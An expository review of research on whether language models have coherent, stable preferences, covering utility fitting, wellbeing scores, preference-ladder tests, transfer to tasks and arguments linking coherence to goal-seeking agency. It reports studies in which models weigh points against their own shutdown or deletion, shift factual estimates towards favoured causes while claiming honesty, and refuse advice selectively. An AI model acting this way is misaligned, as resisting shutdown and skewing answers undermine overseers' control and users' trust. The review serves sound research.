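The study can't show which stage of training produced the preferences, because every model it lists is a chat or instruct version. Asking base models the same questions would help, although a base model needs a different prompt and may not answer as any one character.

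A preference can be real even if it was learned from others, as many of people's values are. But if a model is answering on behalf of an imagined person or assistant, its utilities should shift when the prompt suggests a different one. If it has values of its own, they should stay fairly stable and affect what it does when nobody is asking about them.

### From preferences to wellbeing

In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Ren, Mazeika and colleagues later applied the method to conversations, covering 56 models. They showed a model two transcripts, formatted as if it had taken part in both, and asked which experience had made it "more happy / less sad". The answers fitted a utility function, and the fit was again better for more capable models. On the *AI Wellbeing* page, average scores range from +2.30 for positive personal reflection to −1.63 for attempts to get around a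 model's safety rules. The models' ratings of their own happiness from 1 to 7 correlated moderately with the fitted utilities (0.47 on average across 42 models). Models given a tool for ending a conversation tended to use it more in conversations with low scores. The researchers conclude that models behave as though they have wellbeing, but take no position on whether models are conscious.

Williams argues that this evidence doesn't distinguish pleasure and pain from preferences, judgments about value, or role-play. The question assumes that the model can be happy or sad, which may prompt it to play a character who can. The link between low scores and ending conversations was much stronger in some models than in others. The link could also arise because models have learned that certain topics are inappropriate, so they both end those conversations and report disliking them. *Functional Welfare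 for AI Safety* (2026) argues instead that welfare-like states already exist in language models and matter for safety. It proposes checking whether different measures of such a state agree and whether the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. For models trained to have higher or lower welfare, it also proposes checking whether they still differ from the original model when both receive the same conversation history.

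## Testing whether a fitted utility function survives changed questions

Mazeika and colleagues tested their utility functions on pairs of outcomes they had left out of the fitting. But every outcome in those pairs had already appeared in other comparisons, in the same words and under the same instructions. Success on this test shows that a model ranks one list consistently when it answers one kind of question, but not what it would choose if an outcome became slightly better or if someone asked differently.

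A ranking can pass this test even when it has nothing to do with value. Suppose a model always picks the outcome with the longer description. Its choices contain no cycles, and a utility function equal to the number of words predicts every left-out pair. A tester could discover the rule only by changing the descriptions.

A stronger test is to change the questions and check whether the choices change only when they should. Improving an option should never make a model less likely to choose it. Rewording a question, or adding background irrelevant to the options, shouldn't change the choice.

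### Improving an outcome in seven steps

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested the first of these requirements on outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. If a model prefers A to B, and prefers an improved version of A to A itself, transitivity requires it to prefer the improved version to B.

*Incoherent Values?* left out outcomes with no agreed better or worse versions, such as careers and films, and outcomes that differ only in amount, such as receiving $50 or $100. For each remaining outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse versions and three better ones, making a ladder of seven steps. In one ladder shown in the slides, the original outcome, "A human is happy for ten minutes", is step 4. Step 1 is a faint flicker of contentment, and step 7 is happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before.

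Another model, GPT-5.5, then checked the ladders. The researchers kept a ladder only if GPT-5.5 chose the better step in at least 95% of direct comparisons, put the shuffled steps in exactly the intended order, and didn't find strong evidence that most steps changed something besides the intended property. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed.

The researchers compared every step with the same 30 rival outcomes. They asked each question 20 times at temperature 0, ten times with the options in each order. Each pairing of a ladder with a rival gives a series of seven choice rates, one for each step. Strict monotonicity is the share of series in which the rate never falls from one step to the next. With 100 ladders and 30 rivals, each model configuration produced about 3,000 series from about 420,000 answers.

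In one series, the alternative to each step of the happiness ladder was saving an alligator from death. GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose the person's happiness less often at step 4 than at step 3, and less often at step 7 than at step 6.

### Results for 16 configurations

When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. When they compared ladder options with the rivals, only 59.5% of series were strictly monotone on average. The table also shows how often the Jonckheere–Terpstra test found a rising trend, in which the model tended to choose the ladder option more often as that option improved, even with some reversals.

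| Model | Strictly monotone, reasoning off | Strictly monotone, reasoning on | Rising trend, reasoning off | Rising trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
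| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | | 81.5% | |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | | 83.6% | |
| Mistral Small | | 59.8% | | 84.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% | | 87.4% | |

Reasoning raised strict monotonicity at every size of GPT-5.4, by 17 to 33 percentage points. The smallest version with reasoning scored higher than the largest without it. Opus gained 4 points and Nemotron gained 2, while GLM-4.5 Hybrid lost 9. The output limit was 150 to 200 tokens for GPT-5.4 with reasoning and 3,000 for the other three, so the amount of reasoning may have differed.

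Size alone didn't predict the score. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full-size GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning mode, also beat GPT-5.4 in both settings, though only narrowly when GPT-5.4 reasoned. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't emerge with scale. They suggest that distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, might make the small model more coherent, but they didn't test this. How much the finding about scale undermines the 2025 claim depends on what strict monotonicity measures.

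### How an indifferent model would score

A model that is indifferent among all seven steps and the rival has coherent preferences. If its 20 answers at each step were independent coin tosses, two neighbouring steps would get the same count 12.5% of the time. The better step would get the lower count in half of the remaining cases, so the series would dip between those two steps about 44% of the time. Only about 0.2% of the model's series would have no dip in any of the six comparisons.

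Even if the model slightly prefers the better step, its observed choice rate can fall by chance. If the true rate rose from 50% to 55% between two steps, the observed rate would still fall about 32% of the time with 20 independent answers at each step.

Temperature 0 removes most of this randomness. But the ten repeats then add little information, and each step has only two distinct prompts, one for each order. A nearly indifferent model can still change its answer when the wording of the next step slightly favours one letter. If each of the two prompts were equally likely to produce either answer, neighbouring steps would show a dip 31% of the time, and about 3% of series would pass.

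An indifferent model that always answered "A" would choose the ladder option in exactly half the trials at every step, so all its series would be flat and would pass. Three equally indifferent models could therefore score 0.2%, 3% and 100%, depending only on how they break ties.

Flat series also pass when the rival is so much better or worse that no step changes the choice. This is coherent, but it is an easy test. Opus 4.6, whose choice rates barely changed from step to step, had the highest strict monotonicity and the fewest series with a rising trend. Across all 16 configurations, these two scores have a correlation of about −0.5. Reasoning also reduced the share of series with a rising trend in all six models tested with and without it, so part of its benefit may come from models responding less to the steps rather than ordering them better.

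A series that stays at 50% while the option improves could also indicate a preferential gap, as with the Fabergé egg that gains a dollar. The ladders provide the small improvements needed to look for such gaps, but strict monotonicity counts these series as passes. A tester would need to report them separately and check the answers for each order of the options, because a model that always picks the same letter also produces a flat series.

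The appendix to *Incoherent Values?* describes two ways to check for chance reversals. One simulates new answers from the observed choice rates and counts how often a series passes. The other counts only reversals too large for the uncertainty in the two rates to explain. The paper doesn't report results for either, so the 59.5% average includes an unknown number of chance reversals.

### How serious the reversals are

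The requirement is strict because a series fails if even one of its six comparisons shows a dip. If dips were independent and equally likely at every step, dips in only about 8% of neighbouring pairs would lower the average pass rate to 59.5%.

A dip does not always create a preference cycle. Suppose a model always prefers step 5 to step 4, but chooses step 4 over the rival 90% of the time and step 5 over it only 85% of the time. This violates moderate stochastic transitivity, but the model still usually prefers both steps to the rival. A cycle occurs only if the rate falls from above 50% to below it, so that the model usually chooses step 4 over the rival and the rival over step 5.

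Isotonic regression gives some idea of the size of the reversals. It fits each series with the closest curve that never reverses direction, and R² measures how much of the variation that curve explains, from 0 to 1. The average R² was 0.932. A strictly monotone series matches its curve exactly and scores 1, so if flat series also count as 1, the series that failed must have averaged about 0.83.

For comparison, a model that rejected the ladder option at steps 1, 2 and 5 and always chose it at the other four would score 0.61, so most failures are probably milder than that complete reversal. Falling curves can also score high, so a high score alone doesn't show that the model preferred better steps.

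The trend test does check direction, and it found a rising trend in 77.2% of series. But it treats the 20 answers at each step as independent. Suppose a model rejects the ladder option at every step except step 7, where it chooses the option in one of the two orders. At temperature 0, that one changed answer would be repeated ten times, and the test would find a highly significant trend. The 77.2% figure may therefore overstate how often models respond to the steps.

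Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to 80% of the step–rival pairs and used it to predict the choices on the rest. They measured how often the statistical model gave the ladder option a higher probability in a trial where the language model chose it than in a trial where the language model chose the rival. The average was 91.8%, compared with 66.4% after they shuffled the step labels. The steps clearly affect choices, even though language models often don't follow their exact order.

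The researchers acknowledge that some neighbouring steps may be too similar to tell apart. In one part of their audit, only 9 of the 146 ladders had clear evidence that every step changed just the intended property. The evidence was inconclusive for another 115, which were not excluded for that reason. So at least 91 of the final 100 ladders were inconclusive on this point.

The similarity between steps can't explain every model's low score, though. GPT-5.4 without reasoning ordered the steps correctly in 99.0% of direct comparisons. Neighbours make up 6 of the 21 pairs on a ladder, so it misordered at most 3.5% of neighbours, even if every error fell on them. Yet its score of 41.3% would require dips in about 14% of neighbouring pairs. The remaining dips must come from comparisons with the rivals, because the model is nearly indifferent, is sensitive to wording, or has values that really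 conflict.

The researchers argue that ordinary noise doesn't explain the failures, because they were concentrated in certain subjects. Without reasoning, strict monotonicity averaged 38% for personal freedom, 40% for religion and 68% for life and species. They suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training data. But these averages come from three, one and four ladders respectively, and noise needn't affect all subjects equally, since it has more effect where the ladder options and rivals are close in value.

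The base model's 10.1% is also hard to compare with the other scores. The researchers scored it from log-probabilities instead of written answers, which can reveal tiny differences that would appear as ties in written answers at temperature 0. They report in their appendix that the base model had a strong trend in the wrong direction, but 87.4% of its series had a rising trend according to the trend test. Until someone resolves that conflict, the score is weak evidence for the researchers' view that base models contain many characters and that post-training selects among them.

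### Trading points against shutdown and deletion

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, also varied an outcome step by step, but asked about consequences for the model itself. In their game, the model is told to maximise its points. It chooses 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, but choosing 3 also brings a harm of stated intensity from 0 to 10. Five versions of the game each use a different harm: reduced computing capacity, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In a sixth version, choosing 2 brings free time instead.

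If a model weighs a harm against the points, it should choose 3 less often as the harm grows. The researchers tested 48 combinations of model and category across eight models, with 50 separate runs at each of the 11 intensities.

Intensity had a statistically significant effect on choices in 23 combinations. The researchers found meaningful coherence in only five, where the choices changed by a large enough amount without reversing:

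- Gemini 2.5 Pro gradually gave up the third point as capability restrictions became more severe.
- GPT-4o switched abruptly when the harm was reduced computing capacity.
- Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched abruptly when the harm was deletion.

Opus 4.1 took the third point when there was no threat of deletion and gave it up at every higher intensity. Sonnet 4.5 switched from taking the point to giving it up between intensities 4 and 5.

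These five combinations met a strict standard, because a single reversal between intensities 0 and 10 ruled a combination out. Sonnet 4.5's rate of choosing its usual option varied by 100 percentage points as capability restrictions changed, but Mikaelson and colleagues classed its behaviour as "weak" because the change wasn't steady. They found 17 weak combinations in all.

Another 26 combinations showed no trade-off, but a model can have coherent preferences without making one. Opus 4.1's choices didn't change at all with the severity of capability restrictions. A model that always takes three points is consistently following the goal in its instructions. It may give the harm no weight, give it less weight than the points, or treat the threat as false. Clear, steady trade-offs were rare in the study, but the other 43 combinations don't all show conflicting preferences.

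A model might also avoid shutdown only because it would lose points in later rounds. To test this, the researchers told models that the current round was the last. The resulting changes didn't fit a model that only maximised points over the whole game.

### Changing the frame without changing the payoffs

In Federal Reserve research, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) asked models to divide money in games like the dictator game, where one player decides how much to share with another. Most models favoured equal splits. The researchers fitted Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's standard utility function, which subtracts a penalty from a player's payoff for having more or less than the other player.

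Suppose a player divides $10 with another player and incurs a penalty of β for each dollar by which its share is larger. Giving away a dollar costs the player $1 but reduces its lead by $2, which lowers the penalty by 2β. The player therefore does best by giving until the shares are equal if β is above 0.5, and by keeping everything if β is below 0.5. The fitted functions indicated a stronger dislike of inequality than people showed in similar experiments.

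Reframing the task, for example by hiding its social context, shifted choices towards maximising the player's own payoff. Control vectors, which alter a model's internal activations, also shifted choices this way. Assigning a persona had less effect. A utility function fitted to the original game would therefore predict choices poorly in the reframed game.

A different choice after a question is reworded doesn't necessarily mean that the preferences conflict. A person may split money equally with someone else but not care how they divide it between their own two accounts. If the new wording removes any sign that someone else will receive the money, it also removes the reason to share. Only changes that preserve the reasons for the choice can test whether a preference is stable.

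Cook and colleagues also used a job-search task, in which the model accepts an offer or waits for a better one. A model's choices suggest how much it discounts future pay, but some appeared inconsistent, and a single set of preferences could not always explain them.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues varied the context more widely, placing pairwise questions in five deployment contexts and collecting more than a million choices from five models. Context affected the results more than paraphrasing, temperature or whether the model reasoned. For a set of 50 outcomes, the order of the categories stayed much the same, but the order within a category often changed. Exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region a model values as much as one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

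The underlying choices may have changed very little. In the earlier example about lives, the curve was nearly flat (a slope of 0.2 and variances of 1), so a change of context that raised one group's share from 50% to 55% at equal numbers would produce a shift of about this size. A fitted function may therefore give a reliable broad ranking but very unreliable exchange rates.

### Weak and strong preferences

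Daniel Paleka, lead author of the forecasting checks described earlier, places preferences on a spectrum from strong to weak. Nottingham quotes his definitions in *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions*. Strong preferences persist across reasonable changes in context, wording and framing, while weak preferences are tendencies that appear in averages over many trials but "flip under different conditions".

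The strength of a preference in this sense depends on whether it holds across contexts, not on how consistently the model chooses within each one. Suppose a tester asks two models to choose between x and y in ten contexts. One model picks x 80% of the time in every context. The other always picks x in eight contexts and always picks y in the other two. Both pick x 80% of the time overall, so a utility function fitted to the pooled answers would treat them alike. But the first model's preference is strong because it never flips, while the second's is weaker because it flips in two contexts.

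Nottingham, who has tried to extract utility functions from language models, now doubts that these functions are a useful way to think about the models' behaviour. She prefers to describe a model by its probabilities of moving from one state to the next. One of her reasons is that language models answer partly at random, but that alone isn't a strong objection, because the Thurstonian model allows for random choices. Preferences that flip with context are a bigger problem, because a function fitted in one context can then be wrong in another, however many answers the tester collects.

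A direct test is to fit a utility function in one context and use it to predict choices in another. The tester should also use it to predict new answers in the original context, to measure how much random variation lowers accuracy. Any further loss of accuracy is due to the change of context. Reporting how many pairs have a different majority choice in the new context would show whether this loss comes from near-ties or from reversals of clear preferences.

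Letting models stay neutral can also separate weak preferences from strong ones. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 24 models endorsed with the choices they made in specific situations. When models could answer neutrally or abstain while stating their values, the researchers could exclude weak signals, and the remaining values matched the models' choices much more closely. This improvement applies only to the values that models were willing to state.

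## Testing whether measured preferences guide behaviour in other tasks

Even if a model states the same preference when a question is reworded, this only shows how it answers questions about preferences. A model may rank saving 60 giant pandas above saving one cockroach, but that ranking may not affect how it writes an essay or advises a user. The free-form questions in *Utility Engineering*, such as which painting to save from a fire, don't test this, because they are also questions about what the model prefers.

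### How a transfer test works

In a transfer test, the tester first measures a model's preferences, for example by fitting a utility function to pairwise choices. The tester then gives the model a different task, changes only the outcome at stake, and checks whether the model behaves differently for outcomes it ranked high. The two stages need separate requests, as in other consistency tests.

If behaviour doesn't change, the preference may have no influence on it, or the task may not be able to show that influence. For example, a model that already solves every maths problem it can will get the same score whatever the reward. The second stage therefore needs a positive control, another change to the prompt that does alter the behaviour. If the control has an effect and the preferred outcome doesn't, the tester can rule out the task and the scoring as the reason.

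### Writing for a preferred cause

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a test of this kind on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first needed tasks on which the models could do better or worse. Their post about the study, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, reports that a prompt demanding the model's "absolute best effort" didn't raise scores on GPQA, AIME 2024 or LiveCodeBench, which test science, mathematics and programming. The prompt did improve some kinds of writing, so they used four writing tasks: persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports and Chinese-to-English translations.

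To measure preferences, they fitted a Thurstonian model to each language model's choices on four lists of 136 to 168 outcomes. Three lists described saving some number of people of a given religion or from a given country, or of animals of a given species. The fourth contained political policies. The 28 fitted utility functions correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and the worst predicted 88.9%. Within a single religion, country or species, the fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with the number saved.

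In the second stage, the prompt told the model that it was entering a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won. In one example, the model had to argue that cities should expand bike lanes at the expense of street parking, and the prize was a conservation project to save 60 giant pandas. The researchers compared pairs of texts whose prompts differed only in the outcome. One outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. A panel of three other language models judged which text was better, without seeing the outcomes.

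The table shows the results of this comparison and three controls, leaving out pairs that the panel called a tie.

| First prompt | Second prompt | First text judged better | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal for maximum effort | No appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
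| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

In the effort and role controls, every prompt offered funding for the same healthcare project at a children's hospital. The harmful causes included research into bioweapons that target ethnic groups. Some models refused to write for these causes, and the researchers removed the refusals before judging.

The appeal for effort clearly improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. It made essays about 17 words longer on average, with deeper arguments and more unusual words. The preferred outcome had no clear effect in any combination, and no measured feature of the texts differed reliably between high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes.

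### What the null result excludes

The absence of a clear effect in all 28 combinations is weaker evidence than it looks. Each combination had 300 pairs of texts, but the panel called more than half of all pairs a tie, which left about 138 decided pairs per combination. After the correction for 28 tests, a combination with that many decided pairs needed a win rate of about 63% to count as a clear effect. Preferences could therefore have improved the writing modestly in every combination without any combination reaching 63%.

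The average across all combinations is more informative, and it implies that any overall effect on quality is small. Even if the true average were at the top of its interval, 53.6%, the judges would have favoured the high-ranked outcome in about 25% of all pairs and the low-ranked one in about 21%.

Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the models were already writing as well as they could. Texts for high-ranked outcomes did no better than texts written for the children's hospital without the appeal for effort (48.6%). Adding the appeal improved the hospital texts substantially, so the models had been able to write better. Letting them reason before writing the essays didn't produce an effect either.

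A model with no reason to save effort might write its best essay for any outcome it wanted. The comparison would then show no difference in three of the four lists, where even the low-ranked outcomes were good, such as saving one person instead of 1,000. But the appeal for effort counts against this explanation. A model that wanted to save 1,000 people, believed the offer and knew how to write a better essay should have written it without being urged to. For most of these models, at least one of those conditions must be false.

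One reader of the post suggested that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. The researchers replied that harmful causes had changed the models' writing in the same competition format, and that the models' written reasoning showed belief in the offer much more often than suspicion. The first reply isn't decisive, because a model trained to avoid helping with bioweapons might react to a mention of them whether or not it believes that an essay about bike lanes will fund them.

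Training may also have taught models to put in the effort a request calls for, regardless of who benefits. The prompts also told the model to focus only on the topic, which it could have taken as an instruction to ignore the prize. In that case, the model might have preferences that affect its behaviour elsewhere but not in these tasks.

Preferences may also matter more when a model dislikes the outcome. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest gap in utility, the high-ranked side won 57.3% of the time. In their post, Zhou and Ackerman attribute this to the policy list, where models seemed to write worse for policies they ranked low, rather than better for those they ranked high. This could be chance, since win rates showed no significant trend as the gap grew. But it resembles the result for harmful causes, and both would fit a model that makes less effort for bad causes and no extra effort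 for good ones.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences measured by pairwise choices don't act as incentives, and they suggest in the post that seemingly misaligned preferences are therefore probably not a safety concern. Their results support the first conclusion well for the writing tasks and models they tested, though they didn't test the most capable models available. The claim about safety doesn't follow, because a model could write equally well for every cause and still steer users towards the causes it prefers.

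### Advice, refusals and test scores

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* whether models steer users in this way. They asked five unnamed models to choose between every pair of 72 possible donation recipients, and ranked the recipients from these choices. Each model also ranked 36 of the recipients directly in a single list, and the correlations between the two rankings were 0.91 to 0.92.

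In separate requests, a user asked each model which of two recipients to donate to. The ranking of recipients based on this advice correlated with the model's own preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.91.

The models often refused to give advice, and they refused more often when they ranked the recipients lower (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83). Three of the models also stated different reasons for refusing depending on the recipient. They called the choice a personal decision in 96% to 99% of refusals about their most preferred recipients, but in only 51% to 61% of refusals about their least preferred recipients, where they more often said that they had to stay neutral.

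The results for task performance were much weaker. In one test, models answered yes/no questions about short passages from the BoolQ benchmark, and the prompt said that correct answers would help the user win money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, one tended to be less accurate for them, and two showed no relationship between preference and accuracy.

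A rank correlation measures how regular a relationship is, not how large, so the correlations of 0.55 and 0.64 for the first two models can reflect small effects. For the model with the higher correlation, accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5%. Averaging over thousands of questions makes a difference this small visible.

Slama and colleagues found no effect on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, or on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. They used only each model's five most and five least preferred recipients, on 53 GAIA tasks and 16 Cybench tasks, and warn that they could have missed small effects. Models may also do their best on such tasks by default, as they seemed to on the benchmarks that Zhou and Ackerman tried first.

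The result for advice is strong partly because the two questions are similar. Both name two recipients and ask the model to pick one, so a model could answer both from a general impression of how well people regard each recipient. The researchers also point out that the request for advice acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have given the model permission to use its own preferences.

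Refusing is less like stating a preference, but a third factor could also explain the link between preferences and refusals. If a recipient is controversial, a model might both rank it low and be cautious about advising on it. Slama and colleagues acknowledge their correlations don't show that preferences cause the behaviour. They think the results probably reflect associations learned in training rather than the pursuit of goals, and suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress preferences when a user needs a task done.

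The cause makes little difference to users, though. Someone who asks one of these models where to donate will usually get a recommendation that matches the model's ranking, and may not know the ranking exists.

### Costs inferred from medical decisions

A tester can also infer preferences from decisions and then check whether those preferences hold when the decision changes slightly. Yamin, Tang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research did this with medical diagnosis in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026). They gave models cases of patients who might have heart disease or diabetes, children with fever, and crying infants. For each patient, the models gave the probability of a condition and, in a separate request, chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision.

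The researchers then looked for the penalties for a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral that best explained the decisions. Suppose these penalties are 1, 5 and 0.5, and the probability of the condition is p. Diagnosing the condition has an expected penalty of 1 − p, and ruling it out has an expected penalty of 5p. The decision with the lowest expected penalty is to rule it out when p is below 0.1, diagnose it when p is above 0.5, and defer in between. A tester can therefore estimate the ratios between the penalties from the probabilities at which a model changes its decision.

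The researchers also asked the models to state the costs they would use. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the model's probabilities, gave the decision the model made. For the last column, the researchers included the model's earlier probability in the prompt and fitted the costs again.

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, probability in the prompt |
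|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The stated costs predicted the models' decisions poorly. Models often exaggerated how much worse they considered a missed case than a false alarm. But the comparison favours the fitted costs, because the researchers chose them to match those same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time, and any sufficiently low cost of deferral can explain that.

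The models could only partly adopt a different set of costs. When a prompt specified the costs, the cost ratios inferred from the new decisions usually moved towards the specified ratios but often fell short or overshot. GPT-5 with high reasoning came close to the target most often, while DeepSeek-R1's ratios were the most likely to move in the wrong direction.

Yamin and colleagues also gave the models an accurate probability for each patient. If a model's costs were stable, a tester could predict how much this would help by keeping the costs fixed and changing only the probability. The predicted improvement correlated at −0.26 with the actual improvement. Seeing a probability made the models less willing to defer, as if they now assigned deferring a higher cost. The fitted costs described decisions under one prompt fairly well, but not after the probability was added.

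### Questionnaires and strategic games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared preferences measured by questionnaire with preferences inferred from games. The questionnaire had 15 sets of choices, such as how to divide money with another person or whether to give up money for an environmental cause. Most were adapted from behavioural economics. In the games, the motives behind these choices conflicted, and the model had to plan over as many as five rounds.

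In one game, each player gets 10 tokens a round and decides how many to contribute to a common project. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor and gives 0.8 to the other player. The contributor then loses 0.4 on each token, and the other player gains 0.8. A player that cares only about these two payoffs should contribute if it gives more than a third of the total weight to the other's payoff. In the second game, players contribute to avert a shared loss, and in the third, they decide how much to take from a shared resource that can collapse.

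A player might contribute little because it is selfish or because it doesn't think about later rounds. Abels and colleagues therefore jointly estimated each model's priorities and how it makes decisions. The priorities were how much weight it gives to its own payoff, the other player's payoff, inequality and the environment. The estimate of how it makes decisions included whether it looks only one round ahead, repeats its last move or sometimes chooses at random. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, and gave each model 24 personas with different priorities.

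Preferences measured by the questionnaire didn't consistently predict how the language models played the games. A statistical model fitted to one game did help predict play in the others, which suggests that the games reveal something about the language models' decisions that the questionnaire doesn't measure.

The consistency across games doesn't necessarily reflect a stable set of values. Every game included the same persona instructions, so some of the consistency may come from following them. The fitted models also included habits such as repeating a move, which could carry over from game to game but had no role in the questionnaire's one-off choices.

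According to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, broad personality traits predict specific behaviour only weakly even in people, and asking people whether they intend to do a particular thing works substantially better. A tester who wants to predict how a model will manage a shared resource should probably measure its preferences in a similar situation.

### Which behaviour preferences predict

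Preferences can also influence answers that are supposed to be neutral. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise, or the reverse. Most models' estimates shifted towards the side that helped the good cause. In one example, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause, and Claude Opus 4.6 revised its estimate from 54 million to 36 million while insisting that it was being honest.

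The giraffe bet is no more believable than the essay competition's sponsor, so disbelief alone probably doesn't explain Zhou and Ackerman's null result, though the two studies mostly used different models. The bet set a good cause against a bad one, whereas most outcomes in the essay competition were good. A model could also decide the bet's result by changing one number, while a better essay only improved the chance of winning.

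For most of their tasks, Betley and colleagues inferred a model's values from the same behaviour those values were meant to explain, so those tasks don't fully test transfer. In one exception, they first asked models how much they liked various leisure activities. Then, in a separate context, a user asked the model to break a tie by choosing randomly between two activities. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had said they preferred.

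Betley and colleagues also report an exploratory experiment in which models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This is the clearest sign in these studies that preferences can affect effort, but the experiment needs repeating with preferences measured beforehand and with controls like Zhou and Ackerman's.

So far, measured preferences are best at predicting what a model recommends, which option it picks when the user leaves the choice open, and which requests for advice it refuses. They predict little or nothing about whether the quality of its writing or factual answers changes with who benefits. A plausible reason is that requests for advice leave room for the model's preferences to affect the response, while the standard for a good essay or a correct answer is the same whoever benefits.

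## What coherent answers show about agency

Some AI safety researchers have argued that coherence is a sign of agency. Agency here means pursuing goals across situations and adapting the means to the circumstances. Their argument is older than today's language models:

1. An agent that doesn't act as an expected utility maximiser will sometimes make dominated choices, which leave it worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none.
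2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems won't make dominated choices.
3. So they will act as expected utility maximisers.
4. Anything that acts as an expected utility maximiser pursues goals.
5. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will pursue goals.

EJT sets out steps 1 to 3 and notes that writers typically go on to conclude that such systems will seek power and resist shutdown. Results like those in *Utility Engineering* seem to make steps 1 and 2 unnecessary, since there is no need to predict that a language model's answers will fit a utility function if they already do. But the conclusion that the model is an agent still depends on step 4.

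### Do incoherent agents have to lose?

EJT objects that no theorem establishes step 1. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects four axioms to expected utility, and the statistician Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem, but neither involves losses. Dutch book arguments do involve losses, but they restrict an agent's probabilities, not its preferences.

The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions after making observations. Under the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possibility a nonzero probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

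Money pumps aren't theorems, because they depend on assumptions about how an agent responds to a series of offers. Completeness is the most important axiom here, since Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three assume it. In the earlier example, someone has a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album, and an extra dollar doesn't settle it. Suppose they hold the egg and a dollar, and a trader offers to swap both for the album, then the album for the egg alone. They might accept both offers and end up a dollar poorer.

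But their preferences don't require them to accept either offer. They can avoid the loss by never taking an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, they would refuse the egg alone. EJT argues that this policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness and never makes it act against its preferences. The argument assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming, and can reason backwards from the last one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) credits Petersen (2023) with formalising the argument and adds that many decision theorists don't consider completeness a requirement of rationality.

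One answer to EJT is that an agent following this policy will look much like an expected utility maximiser. If it takes the album and then refuses the egg, its choices fit a ranking with the album on top, and if it keeps the egg and the dollar, they fit a different ranking. It behaves roughly as if it had picked a utility function at random and stuck to it. On this view, no single utility function describes the agent over many fresh starts, but the difference may not matter much within one long series of choices. Another answer is that traders can still exploit an agent whose preferences form a cycle. EJT's policy doesn't prevent this, because it requires transitive preferences.

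The policy also requires the agent to remember earlier offers, which a model can't do when each question comes in a separate request. Suppose a model has the same gap and a tester forces it to choose. It would pick the egg with the dollar over the egg alone, but it might also pick the album over the egg with the dollar, and the egg alone over the album. The tester would record a preference cycle, though the model's strict preferences contain none. In a single conversation, where it could see its earlier choices, the model might never lose money. A tester who uses separate requests can't distinguish this model from one that a trader could exploit.

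### Would an incoherent system change?

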